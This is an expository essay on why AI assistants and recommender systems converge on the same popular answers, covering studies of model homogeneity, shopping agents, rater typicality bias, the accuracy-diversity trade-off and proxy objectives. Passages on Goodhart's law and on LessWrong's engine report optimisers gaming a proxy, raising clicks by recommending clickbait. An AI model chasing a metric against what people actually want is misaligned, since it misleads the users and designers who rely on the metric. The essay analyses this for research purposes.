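Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as for slogans and product descriptions. Each of the 25 models in their main results answered each request 50 times. They converted every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between vectors, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

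Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote the same motto word for word for a page about success and wealth.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers would be if they expressed different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of such answers to the same request. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Two metaphors about time, for example, share a subject and a format whatever they compare time to. But pairs of the answers that Jiang and colleagues collected exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected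 human answers for comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, and 18% used the next most common comparison, a sculptor. Some answers offered several metaphors, but among those with only one, 85% used the river. If two people each got one of these single-metaphor answers at random, there would be about a 72% chance that both got the river.

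Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so this example overstates how much models usually converge. It shows, though, that newer models from different companies can still favour the same answer. The example concerns metaphors rather than recommendations, but assistants that each name a single film could converge in the same way.

### What shopping agents buy

Shopping agents seem to agree less on which products to buy. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy one product at a time from a mock online shop with eight products in each of eight categories, and shuffled the products' positions between trials. An agent with no preferences would buy each product in a category 12.5% of the time.

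Claude chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. In some categories, purchases were concentrated on a few products, and some staplers never sold. Customers who use the same model may therefore end up with the same products, but which products they get depends on the model and can change suddenly with an update. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially although the products were the same. In a later version of the paper, Allouah and colleagues describe the agents' choices as homogeneous but unstable.

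The agents were told that the customer had no particular requirements and that they should choose what would suit a typical person. That is close to asking for the broadly liked option, so their concentrated purchases aren't surprising. An agent that knew its customer's tastes might spread its purchases more widely.

To find out what drives the choices, the researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges. The table shows what would happen to a product that an agent initially chose 10% of the time. The row for reviews follows from the paper's estimates.

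| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

An average rating measures average approval, so these agents favour broadly liked products even when nobody has trained them on the ratings. Purchases also lead to more reviews, which lead to more purchases. A small early lead could therefore grow as it does in a conventional recommender's feedback loop, although the experiment didn't follow sales over time.

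All three agents preferred products in the top row of the page, but they differed in which columns they preferred. Shuffling the products would distribute this advantage among them, whereas a real shop that showed every agent the same order would favour the same few products every time. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, so even a simple statement of a customer's preferences can change what an agent buys.

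Allouah and colleagues didn't test human shoppers in the same shop, so their experiment can't show whether replacing human shoppers with agents would make purchases more concentrated. They note that people also favour highly ranked and endorsed products, and that the agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for people.

### What causes the convergence?

An assistant might suggest a famous film because it doesn't know the user, because the title is common in its training text, because human raters prefer familiar answers, or because its training rewards average approval. All four causes can be present at once, and researchers have tested some of them much more directly than others.

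The best evidence concerns the lack of information about the user. In the second study by Matz and colleagues, the generic agent and the profile agent used the same model and catalogue, but the generic agent's recommendations were far less distinctive than people's own choices, while the profile agent's were well above them in distinctiveness. The personalised prompt also told the model to think carefully about the person's preferences, but that instruction alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. The result also fits the theory, since the broadly liked option is the right choice for a user the system knows nothing about.

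The role of training text is much less certain. Matz and colleagues argue that language models favour what is statistically common in their training data, but their experiments didn't vary that data. Popular films also tend to have higher ratings and more written about them, so we can't tell from a model's preference for popular films which of these matters. A direct test would train two models on texts that differed only in how often they mentioned certain films. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different companies' models may resemble each other because they share training data or learn from each other's output, but the companies don't publish enough detail to check.

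Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, put the blame on the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias. If $q$ is the probability of an answer before fine-tuning, they model its reward as

$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \ln q,$$

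where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which doesn't affect the argument.) Putting this reward into the formula for the penalised optimum gives

$$p^* \propto q\,e^{r/\beta} = q^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}.$$

Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a model recommended a hit film three times as often as an equally good but lesser-known one. Without typicality bias, the optimal fine-tuned model would keep that ratio. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the ratio becomes $3^2$, or 9 to 1. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, it becomes $3^5$, or 243 to 1. So a mild preference for familiar answers can nearly eliminate the less familiar one.

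*Verbalized Sampling* looked for this bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people tended to rate the one with more predictable wording as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model was used to measure predictability.

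This is good evidence that predictable answers get higher ratings, but it doesn't show that raters are biased. Clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful, and a correctness rating doesn't capture clarity. The analysis also covered only the ratings, so isolating the effect on assistants would require training otherwise identical models with and without the bias.

Researchers have isolated the effect of the reward only in smaller models. Li and colleagues kept the recommender the same and changed only its reward, and removing the item mean from the reward restored much of the lost variety. Comparable tests on commercial assistants would require their developers to retrain them. Jiang and colleagues provide a clue. They collected 25 human judgements of each of many answers and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where individual tastes differed. Such a reward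 model would be a poor guide to answers that some people love and others don't.

### Asking for several answers

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes making a model's answers more varied by asking for several at once, together with their probabilities. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, a user would ask for five and the probability of each. This helps because a model that favours typical responses will give the most typical joke when asked for one, whereas a typical list of jokes is varied. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly did, and human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%.

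Much of this method's benefit probably comes from asking for many answers at once rather than from asking for probabilities, as the results for the agents that picked all their films together suggest. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all possible answers, and the effect of adding probabilities was inconsistent. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to a set of simple questions, asking for probabilities lowered its coverage from 90% to 84% with one prompt format and left it at 68% to 69% with another. For a small Llama model, it made almost no difference with the first format but raised coverage from 72% to 79% with the second.

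Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Many less common answers must therefore survive training, whatever made the models stop giving them as their first answer. So we can't tell from a prompt's success whether typicality bias, the reward or the training text caused the models' answers to converge.

Asking for more answers also doesn't guarantee variety across people, because an assistant could still give everyone the same varied list.

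## Does more variety have to mean lower quality?

A more varied list usually contains more items the user doesn't want, but it can be more likely to contain one they do. Whether variety lowers quality therefore depends on whether a list is judged by its average item or its best one.

### Why variety looks expensive

Researchers often judge a recommender by its precision, the share of recommended items that the user turns out to like. To maximise precision, a recommender picks the items the user is most likely to like, judging each on its own. If a user mostly wants romances and the service has plenty of good ones, every slot goes to a romance. Swapping one for an action film lowers precision, so more variety seems to mean lower accuracy.

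Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, argue that the trade-off between accuracy and diversity comes partly from how accuracy is measured. Precision counts every recommended item, as if the user would consume them all. But most people watch one film in an evening, and a recruiter can interview only a few of the candidates a hiring site suggests. Peng and colleagues call this limit a consumption constraint.

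### Ten slots and one evening

Suppose a service has ten slots to fill for a user who wants a romance with probability 0.7 and an action film with probability 0.3. A film of the wrong genre is worth nothing to the user that evening. The value of a film of the right genre follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so most films are mildly enjoyable and a few are very good. The service can't tell in advance which films will be very good.

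A romance has an expected value of 0.7 and an action film 0.3, so ten romances have the highest total. If the user watches only the best film on the list, we need the expected value of the best of several draws. For $a$ draws from this distribution it is

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1a,$$

which is 2.93 for ten films, 2.59 for seven and 1.83 for three. A list of seven romances and three action films is therefore worth 0.7 × 2.59 + 0.3 × 1.83, or about 2.37, to someone who watches the best one.

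| Romances and action films | Total value of the list | Value of the best film |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 9 and 1 | 6.6 | 2.28 |
| 7 and 3 | 5.8 | 2.37 |
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 2.28 |

With three fewer romances, the best film's value to the user falls only slightly on a romance evening, from 2.93 to 2.59. On an action evening, it rises from zero to 1.83.

Filling the slots one at a time leads to the same list. The $a$-th romance adds 0.7/$a$ to the value of the best film, and the $b$-th action film adds 0.3/$b$. After two romances, a third would add 0.23 and a first action film would add 0.30, so the third slot goes to the action film. By the tenth slot, there are seven romances and three action films. These proportions match how often the user wants each genre, a standard called calibration that the Netflix researcher Harald Steck proposed in 2018. Here, maximising the value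 of the best film produces the match without a separate rule.

### How much variety is best

The general argument rests on diminishing returns. If the user wants category $t$ with probability $p_t$, and $h(a)$ is what they get from a list with $a$ items of the category they want, the list is worth

$$\sum_t p_t\, h(a_t).$$

If the user consumes everything, each item in a category raises $h$ by the same amount, so all the slots go to the most likely category. But if the user consumes only the best item, a twentieth romance adds very little to the first nineteen, and eventually an item from another category raises $h$ more.

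How quickly the returns diminish depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how common exceptionally good items are. Peng and colleagues proved that when a user consumes a fixed number of items from a long list, each category's share is proportional to $p_t^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ depends on the tail.

| Value of an item in the right category | γ | Split for the 70:30 user |
|---|---|---|
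| Satisfactory or not, with the same chance for every item | 0 | 50:50 |
| Anything from 0 to a fixed maximum, all equally likely | 1/2 | 60:40 |
| Exponential | 1 | 70:30 |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto with exponent 2) | 2 | 84:16 |

If values have a maximum, a few romances are enough to get close to it, and adding more is nearly useless. If values have a heavy tail, the next romance could be far better than all the others, so it is worth looking further in the favourite genre.

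The even split in the top row is surprising, because the user still wants romance more than twice as often as the other genre. Suppose a film of the genre the user wants satisfies them half the time. When they want romance, each romance added to the list then halves the chance that none of them satisfies. About 1.2 extra romances therefore make up for the genre's greater popularity, however long the list is. With ten slots the best split is six romances and four of the other genre, and with a hundred it is practically even.

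Average approval per film is the measure of quality closest to a thumbs-up. It is 35% for a list of ten romances and 27% for a list of six romances and four other films. But the chance that the user finds at least one film they like is 70% with the ten romances and 97% with the mixed list. A service that measured approval per film would reject the mixed list.

### When the less promising category deserves more slots

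Shoppers want milk more often than ice cream, yet supermarkets give ice cream far more space. *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2024), the version of the paper published a year later, explains this with its "milk and ice cream theorem". Almost any milk will do, but people are fussy about ice cream.

Suppose 60% of shoppers want milk and each carton would satisfy 70% of them, while 40% want ice cream and each tub would satisfy only 30% of them. The first two of ten slots go to milk. After that most milk buyers have what they need, and seven of the other eight slots go to ice cream. The average product now satisfies 21% of shoppers, compared with 42% if all ten were milk, but the share who find something rises from 60% to 95%. In very long lists, a category's share is proportional to

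$$\frac{1}{\ln\frac{1}{1-q_t}},$$

where $q_t$ is the chance that one of its items satisfies someone who wants that category. Milk would end up with about 23% of the shelf.

A low $q_t$ can also mean the recommender is bad at predicting which items in the category a person will like. When a system scores items one by one, poor data pulls its predictions towards popular titles, but a system that chooses a whole list has a reason to offer more items from a category it predicts poorly.

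All of this assumes that the service won't run out of good items. If its tenth-best romance is poor, a good action film is the better choice even for precision. Peng and colleagues also modelled catalogues in which quality falls from one item to the next. When it falls very steeply, the most precise long list has the same mix of categories as the list most likely to satisfy the user. The trade-off is therefore worst when the service has enough decent romances to fill every slot.

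### Testing the assumptions

The theorems describe very long lists, but the ten-slot calculations show that short ones can behave similarly. The number of items a person consumes matters more than the length of the list. In the exponential example, the seven-three split is still best for someone who watches two or three films. For someone who watches four, the best list has nine romances and one action film, and for five or more it has only romances. In simulations where each film was either satisfactory or not, Peng and colleagues also found that a ten-slot list should contain a single genre if the user can watch five films. Such a user would like only about half of the ten romances, and could watch nearly all of those. With twenty slots and five films watched, the favourite genre's share fell to 60%. Playlists are a difficult case for the theory, because people often listen to most of what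 is on them.

The model also assumes that users can pick out the best film on the list. If they chose at random, ten romances would be worth 0.70 and the seven-three mix 0.58, so variety would lower quality again. People choosing by poster and description probably fall somewhere between choosing at random and always finding the best film.

In the basic model, each user wants exactly one category at a time. Peng and colleagues relaxed this assumption, for the case where each item is either satisfactory or not, by adding users who would be happy with either of two genres. The best split between the genres didn't change, because any list serves these users equally well.

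The model is harder to apply to compromises, because it assumes that a film of the wrong genre is worth nothing. The comedy that 75% of crime, romance and horror fans approve of is a counterexample to that assumption. Suppose the service shows three films to someone it knows nothing about, who needs only one good one. If people's reactions to different comedies are independent, three such comedies will include a good one 98.4% of the time, slightly more often than one film from each of the other genres (97.1%). But if the same quarter of people dislike every comedy, the three comedies succeed only 75% of the time, and the mixed list is much better. Variety protects against failures that similar items share, and a service would need data on whole lists to know how common those failures are.

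The argument also assumes that the service knows the probabilities, but moderate errors in them do little harm. For the 70:30 user, with films that satisfy half of the time, a service that wrongly believed in a 50:50 split would choose five of each genre, and the user would find a good film 96.9% of the time instead of 97.0%. Even a service that was 99% sure of romance would include two action films, and the user would find a good film 92% of the time. The serious error is to rule a genre out, which can easily happen in a feedback loop.

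Peng and colleagues used data from the book site GoodReads, representing books as points in a ten-dimensional space instead of sorting them into separate genres. They compared two lists for each of 206 users. One maximised average closeness to ten books from the user's history, and the other took the closest match to each of the ten in turn. They then drew another book from the history to stand for what the user wanted next. The books in the second list matched it less well on average, but the best of them was a closer match than the best in the first list. However, no reader judged either list, and they assumed that the user would choose the best book.

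### What users think of varied lists

The classic study with real readers is Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*. The researchers started from each user's top 50 predicted books and kept the first. For each later position, they ranked the remaining books twice, once by predicted liking and once by how much their topics differed from those of the books already chosen, then combined the rankings. They varied the weight of the topic ranking from 0% to 90%.

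They applied this to two kinds of collaborative filtering. User-based filtering recommends books that people with similar ratings liked. Item-based filtering recommends books similar to those the user has rated highly, and is prone to repetition. One of the researchers was getting only books by Robert Heinlein from such systems. In an online survey, 2,125 members of the book-sharing site BookCrossing each rated the ten books on one list and then the list as a whole.

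People generally rated individual books lower as the weight on variety rose. Satisfaction with the whole list still improved for the item-based recommender, peaking at a weight of around 40%, where on average no more than three of the ten books had changed. At 90%, people liked the list less than the original. Variety had no measurable effect on satisfaction for the user-based recommender. The item-based improvement was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, so it suggests, but does not establish, that when lists are repetitive to begin with, the best list can have a lower average rating.

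Later studies have been small, and their results vary. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of research on calibration, describes a recipe study in which 32 people gave significantly lower ratings to lists based purely on similarity than to diversified or calibrated ones. In *FedFlex* (2025), which tested film and series recommendations, most participants had no clear preference between the standard and the diversified list. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) found that using substitutes and complements for a product could make shopping recommendations more varied while keeping them relevant.

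Slokom and Bellogin (2026) are less favourable to variety in *Beyond Centralization*, concluding that users prefer personalisation and that variety works best as an option. For 53 days, 22 participants could switch between ordinary personalised film recommendations and a mode in which 60% of the list was chosen for variety of genre. They clicked on 65.4% of recommendations in the ordinary mode and 62.1% in the varied one.

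The data don't support much of a conclusion either way. With 1,867 recommendations in all, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven, even if the recommendations had been split evenly between the modes and every click had been independent. Participants also chose when to switch, so different people may have used each mode, or the same people in different moods. The click-through rate counts every item shown, so it would fall even if the varied list made it easier to find one good film.

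Some null results may have occurred because people didn't notice the variety. Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*, showed people several lists of films or books side by side and asked how diverse they were. Participants generally recognised large differences but often missed smaller ones, and they often disagreed with the researchers' measures even when those were clear. A service can therefore give up some quality for an increase in measured variety that its users don't notice.

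### Raising accuracy and variety together

Some recommenders can gain variety without losing accuracy, even on the standard measures. *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems* (Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues, 2008) combined two ways of scoring an item from the collections of the people who have it. "Heat-spreading" finds the share of each person's collection that overlaps with the user's, then averages those shares, so an obscure album owned by one very similar person can score higher than a hit. "Probabilistic spreading" instead adds up contributions from all of those people, which favours popular items.

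The hybrid divides an item's score by $k^{1-\lambda}$, where $k$ is the number of people who have the item and $\lambda$ runs from 0 for heat spreading to 1 for probabilistic spreading. A matching adjustment applies to the items the user already has. To test the hybrid, the researchers hid 10% of the links between users and items and checked how highly each method ranked the hidden items. The table compares probabilistic spreading, the more accurate of the two methods it combines, with the hybrid at the $\lambda$ that gave the hidden items the best average rank.

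| | Netflix films | RateYourMusic | Delicious web links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of hidden items | 10.6% better | 6.8% better | 1.2% better |
| Precision in the top 20 | +16.5% | +10.8% | −6.0% |
| Difference between users' lists | +28.5% | +20.1% | +22.5% |
| Novelty (higher for less popular items) | +28.8% | +17.2% | +61.7% |

Even on Delicious, another value of $\lambda$ improved all four measures. Accuracy and variety could both rise because probabilistic spreading had relied too heavily on popularity. Removing the item mean from the reward also raised both for Li and colleagues' recommender on sports products. A trade-off between accuracy and variety is unavoidable only once a recommender is making the best use of its data.

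Giving obscure items too much weight still reduced accuracy. On Netflix, pure heat spreading had about a ninth of the precision of random recommendations. But the test also favoured popular items, because a randomly hidden link usually leads to a popular item. When Zhou and colleagues hid only links to items with fewer than 100 users, heat spreading was the most accurate method.

These gains are mainly in variety across people, while the consumption constraint is an argument for list variety. The tests were also offline, so they don't show that anyone was happier with the hybrid's recommendations.

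### Where variety still has a cost

When a service recommends only one item, the best recommendation and the average recommendation are the same. A service that plays the next film automatically, or a chatbot that names one title, can't offer a second option in case the first doesn't suit. Showing the 70:30 user an occasional action film would therefore lower the quality of their recommendations, unless they were tired of romances or the service learned enough from their reaction to make up for it.

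Variety also lowers quality when the service knows that a user's taste is narrow. Suppose a user wants romance 99% of the time, and each film of the right genre has a 40% chance of satisfying them. The first nine slots should all be romances, and the genre of the tenth makes almost no difference. Replacing ten romances with five romances and five action films would reduce the user's chance of finding a good film from 98% to 92%. For the 70:30 user, the same change would raise that chance from 70% to 92%.

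## When is convergence a failure of the objective, and when is it the right answer?

Convergence, where a recommender shows nearly everyone the same few items, is the right answer when one option has to serve everyone, when people's tastes agree, or when the system has too little information about its users to do better. It is a failure when the objective leaves out something users value, when the approval signal is an inaccurate measure of what they like, or when training fails to find the varied recommendations that would score best.

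### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of what they or the users want. Average approval is a proxy for how good the recommendations are for the people who get them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

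The films with the most thumbs-ups may usually be the ones people enjoy most. But a system that searches a whole catalogue for thumbs-ups will also find films that get them for other reasons, and the harder it searches, the more of these it will recommend. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen. One is that the film with the highest measured approval probably got there partly by chance. Another is that a pattern found in ordinary films can fail at the extremes.

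A flawed proxy isn't always harmful, though. If thumbs-ups made every film look twice as good as it is, the service would still recommend the right ones. We need to know what caused convergence to decide whether it is a failure.

### Five causes

Convergence is the right answer when everyone has to share one choice. If all 100 people in the film example are going to the same outdoor screening, the comedy is the best film to show. Convergence is also right when everyone has the same favourite film, because personalisation then adds nothing.

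The comedy can also be the right choice because the service lacks information, as it is when the service knows nothing about a user. The remedy is to learn more about the user rather than to add variety at random.

A third possibility is that the objective omits something users value. The system measures approval of each item correctly, but users also care about things that item-by-item approval doesn't capture, such as discovering a new genre, seeing a range of films over several months, or finding one film they will remember for years.

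A misleading signal measures each item wrongly. Suppose people give a thumbs-up to any film they enjoy at 5 out of 10 or more. Everyone enjoys a certain comedy at 6, while half of users enjoy a cult film at 10 and the other half at 4. The cult film has the higher average enjoyment, 7 compared with 6, but only 50% of users give it a thumbs-up. The comedy gets one from 100% of users because nobody enjoys it at less than 5. Personalisation doesn't solve this, because fans of the cult film give both films the same thumbs-up.

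Finally, training can fail to reach the objective's optimum. The objective may favour different items for different users, yet the trained system recommends the same few to most of them. This happened when Li and colleagues used a personalised score as a reward.

### Telling the causes apart

All five causes can produce the same narrow recommendations, so we can't identify the cause from the recommendations alone. But each cause would produce a different result when something else changes.

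| Cause | What to compare | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared choice | The common option with each person's own best option | Personalisation would gain almost nothing, or only one option is possible |
| Missing information | Random groups of users about whom the system has more and less information | With more information, recommendations spread out and approval rises |
| Missed optimum | The trained system with a direct search for each user's top-scoring item | The direct search gives much more varied recommendations |
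| Misleading signal | The approval signal with careful ratings of the same items | Items with similar approval differ clearly in how much people enjoyed them |
| Omitted value | Random groups who get ordinary and more varied recommendations for months | People with varied recommendations approve of each item no more, but prefer the whole experience |

The test for a missed optimum is the easiest to run, because a developer can use stored data. In Li and colleagues' experiment, searching directly for rankings that the scorer rated highly produced far more variety than the recommender trained on its scores. If the direct search had produced equally narrow rankings, the training would not have been the cause.

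A service could test for missing information by asking a random half of its new users to rate a film of each genre. Comparing new users with long-standing ones would be easier but less reliable, since people who stay for years may have different tastes from those who leave.

Of these tests, only the long experiment can detect that the objective omits a preference for range, because that omission may not be visible until someone has watched thirty films, whereas a misleading signal shows up with one. The long experiment is also the hardest to interpret, because researchers must decide how to ask people whether they prefer the whole experience, and the answers are another proxy. Several causes can be present at once, so a positive result on one test doesn't rule out the other causes.

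### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examine omitted values mathematically. They model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world and a system that optimises only some of them. Their recommender example has four attributes: ad revenue $A$, engagement quality $B$, content diversity $C$ and community well-being $D$. True utility is the sum of all four, and users' limited attention restricts the total:

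$$U = A + B + C + D, \qquad A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100.$$

The designer puts only ad revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because they are easier to measure. Suppose the service starts with a random ranking, which scores 1 on each of those two measures and 7 on each of the other two. The table shows what happens as the system raises the proxy.

| Ad revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
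|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, true utility rises with the proxy, so a company that ran a few experiments during this stage would conclude that its metric worked. After the halfway point, true utility falls while the proxy keeps rising. By the end, true utility is lower than it was under the random ranking.

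Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If any diversity were left, the system could give up a little of it to gain a little more revenue. They also proved that true utility can eventually fall below any given level. Loosely, this result requires that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

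The first condition holds, for instance, if each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility, relative to its cost, than the one before. Total utility and total cost must also each be a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and the cost of adding a little more of any attribute can't shrink to zero. Most people's taste for another similar film probably weakens as they watch more of them.

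The second condition is harder to meet. Variety across people is lowest when everyone sees the same film, so the theorem doesn't imply an unlimited loss for a film service. The recommender example also has a floor, because its squared terms keep diversity and well-being from falling below zero. If everyone does see the same film, the harm depends on how good that film is. The argument also requires variety and approval to compete for something scarce, and the two don't compete when several films tie for the highest approval.

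A small error in the proxy can cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy assigns a twentieth of the final reward to reaching a useful intermediate step. The best policy under that proxy is to stay at the intermediate step for ever.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to forbid the system to change the omitted attributes, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, this would leave the service where it started, because diversity and well-being already take up nearly all of users' attention. The second is to keep changing the proxy. The original proxy is right at the start, when a little more revenue or engagement quality is worth much more than the diversity it displaces. Once all four attributes reach 5, they matter equally, and beyond that point the designer should put diversity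 and well-being into the proxy instead.

Combining the remedies leads to the best outcome. The designer could hold engagement quality and well-being fixed while the system trades revenue against diversity until both reach 5, and then do the same with the other pair. But the designer has to know which attributes currently matter most, and the paper describes well-being as extremely hard to measure.

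### When people choose what they don't want

Platforms often infer what people like from what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this with a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping somebody would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could be more confident that the guest wanted a refill.

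In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each video, there is a probability $q$ that the considered side would still get something out of the next one. There is also a probability $p$, which they call moreishness, that the video appeals to the impulsive side and the user carries on without thinking. A video is worth $v$ on average while the considered side is interested and nothing afterwards, and each one takes time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. If the user opens the app at all, the expected number of videos and the expected net benefit are

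$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each expression covers the videos the user wanted to watch, and the second covers the extra ones. With $q = 0.8$, $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, the user wants five videos on average.

| Moreishness $p$ | Videos watched | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
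| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that raises $p$ and records viewing sees viewing rise steadily until the user suddenly quits. By then the user has been getting less out of every visit for some time, even if the platform's only aim was to please them.

The model has a single user, so it doesn't predict that everyone will get the same videos. But if most people find the same kinds of video hard to resist, a recommender that maximises viewing will converge on those kinds for reasons that have little to do with enjoyment, and the convergence would be a misleading signal of what people like.

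Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result possible if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Engagement can mislead when the most engaging content is more moreish, or when it holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

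A platform can look for signs of moreishness. It can survey people after short and long sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, that suggests the content is good but hard to stop watching. It can check whether fewer people open the app but those who do stay longer. It can also suggest a break and see how many people leave immediately.

The same model gives a reason to be careful with longer menus. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive choice, a page of ten has a 65% chance of triggering at least one. But more options also make the user's considered side more likely to find something good. The paper includes a case where a longer menu led users to watch less and benefit more.

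All of this assumes that a user's considered preferences show what they really want. That is reasonable if the user regrets last night's viewing, but less obviously right if they say in surveys that they want documentaries and then happily watch comedies.

### LessWrong's front page

The developers of LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, ran into several of these problems at once. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* says they used an outside company's recommendation engine, whose workings they couldn't see. The engine learned from whether people clicked on a post, scrolled to the comments, and voted.

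In early results, readers in a randomly assigned test group clicked 20% to 30% more often than those in the control group. The team then looked at the recommendations and found that the engine had achieved this by recommending the posts most like clickbait. The developer said the engine was "good at the stated objective but not my actual objective".

Clicks were a misleading signal, and votes didn't correct it, because people seldom voted and, when they did, seemed to favour the clickbait at least as much as other posts. The engine also kept showing the same posts from the top of its list, because the developers hadn't configured it to rotate them properly. This looks more like an omitted value, since a click counts the same however stale the list has become. The engine also favoured recent posts. The developer guessed that this was because the data came mostly from people reading and voting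 on recent posts, in which case the problem would be missing information about older ones.

The team fixed the rotation and required half of the recommendations to be more than a year old, 30% to be between 30 days and a year old, and 20% to be newer. Clicks fell, which the team accepted. It then mixed the recommendations with the latest posts in equal parts and made this the default for logged-in readers, who could still switch back to only the latest posts.

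An age quota is a crude remedy for clickbait, because old posts can have provocative titles too. The team judged the result mainly by click rates and by whether the recommendations looked good to them, and the developer rated the posts 7 out of 10 for quality. They didn't report testing whether readers valued the older posts more, and one reader switched back after seeing too many posts he already knew. The developers may well have been right about their own forum, however.

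### Reasons not to want more variety

Popular items may be better than obscure ones. A film that millions of people enjoyed is less likely to disappoint than one chosen to add variety, and many people's favourites are popular. But popularity also reflects past exposure. A service can separate quality from exposure by showing popular and obscure items in the same position to randomly chosen users. If the popular items still get more approval from people who don't know they are popular, the service has a good reason to recommend them.

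People may also want to watch what everyone else is watching. Suppose each of the 100 people in the film example talks the next day with another person chosen at random, and the conversation is worth $s$ if they saw the same film. If everyone sees their own group's favourite, average approval is 0.95 and about 34% of pairs have a film in common. If everyone sees the comedy, approval is 0.75 and every pair does. The comedy is better overall if

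$$0.75 + s > 0.95 + 0.34s,$$

which means $s$ has to be above about 0.30. Friends tend to have similar tastes, so the real threshold would probably be higher. But a system that measures only each person's approval of each film would give the conversations no weight at all. An omitted value can therefore lead to too much variety across people as well as too little.

A third objection is that designers who add variety may be imposing their own taste. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, want recommenders to follow what users would choose if they had more information and time to think. Yet they warn that partial success could be worse than the original problem, or at least harder to notice. For example, a system that filters out anger might hide justified anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. In 2021 they added that the evidence of concrete harm from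 recommenders was weak, which makes it harder to justify overriding what people choose.

Some experimental evidence suggests that interventions of this kind can annoy users. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The researchers randomly assigned them to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives meant to be good for society. On average, the alternatives lowered an index of positive experiences by 0.038 standard deviations. This small effect came mainly from two versions, one that added news from a range of outlets and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The researchers suggest that these two versions may have displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

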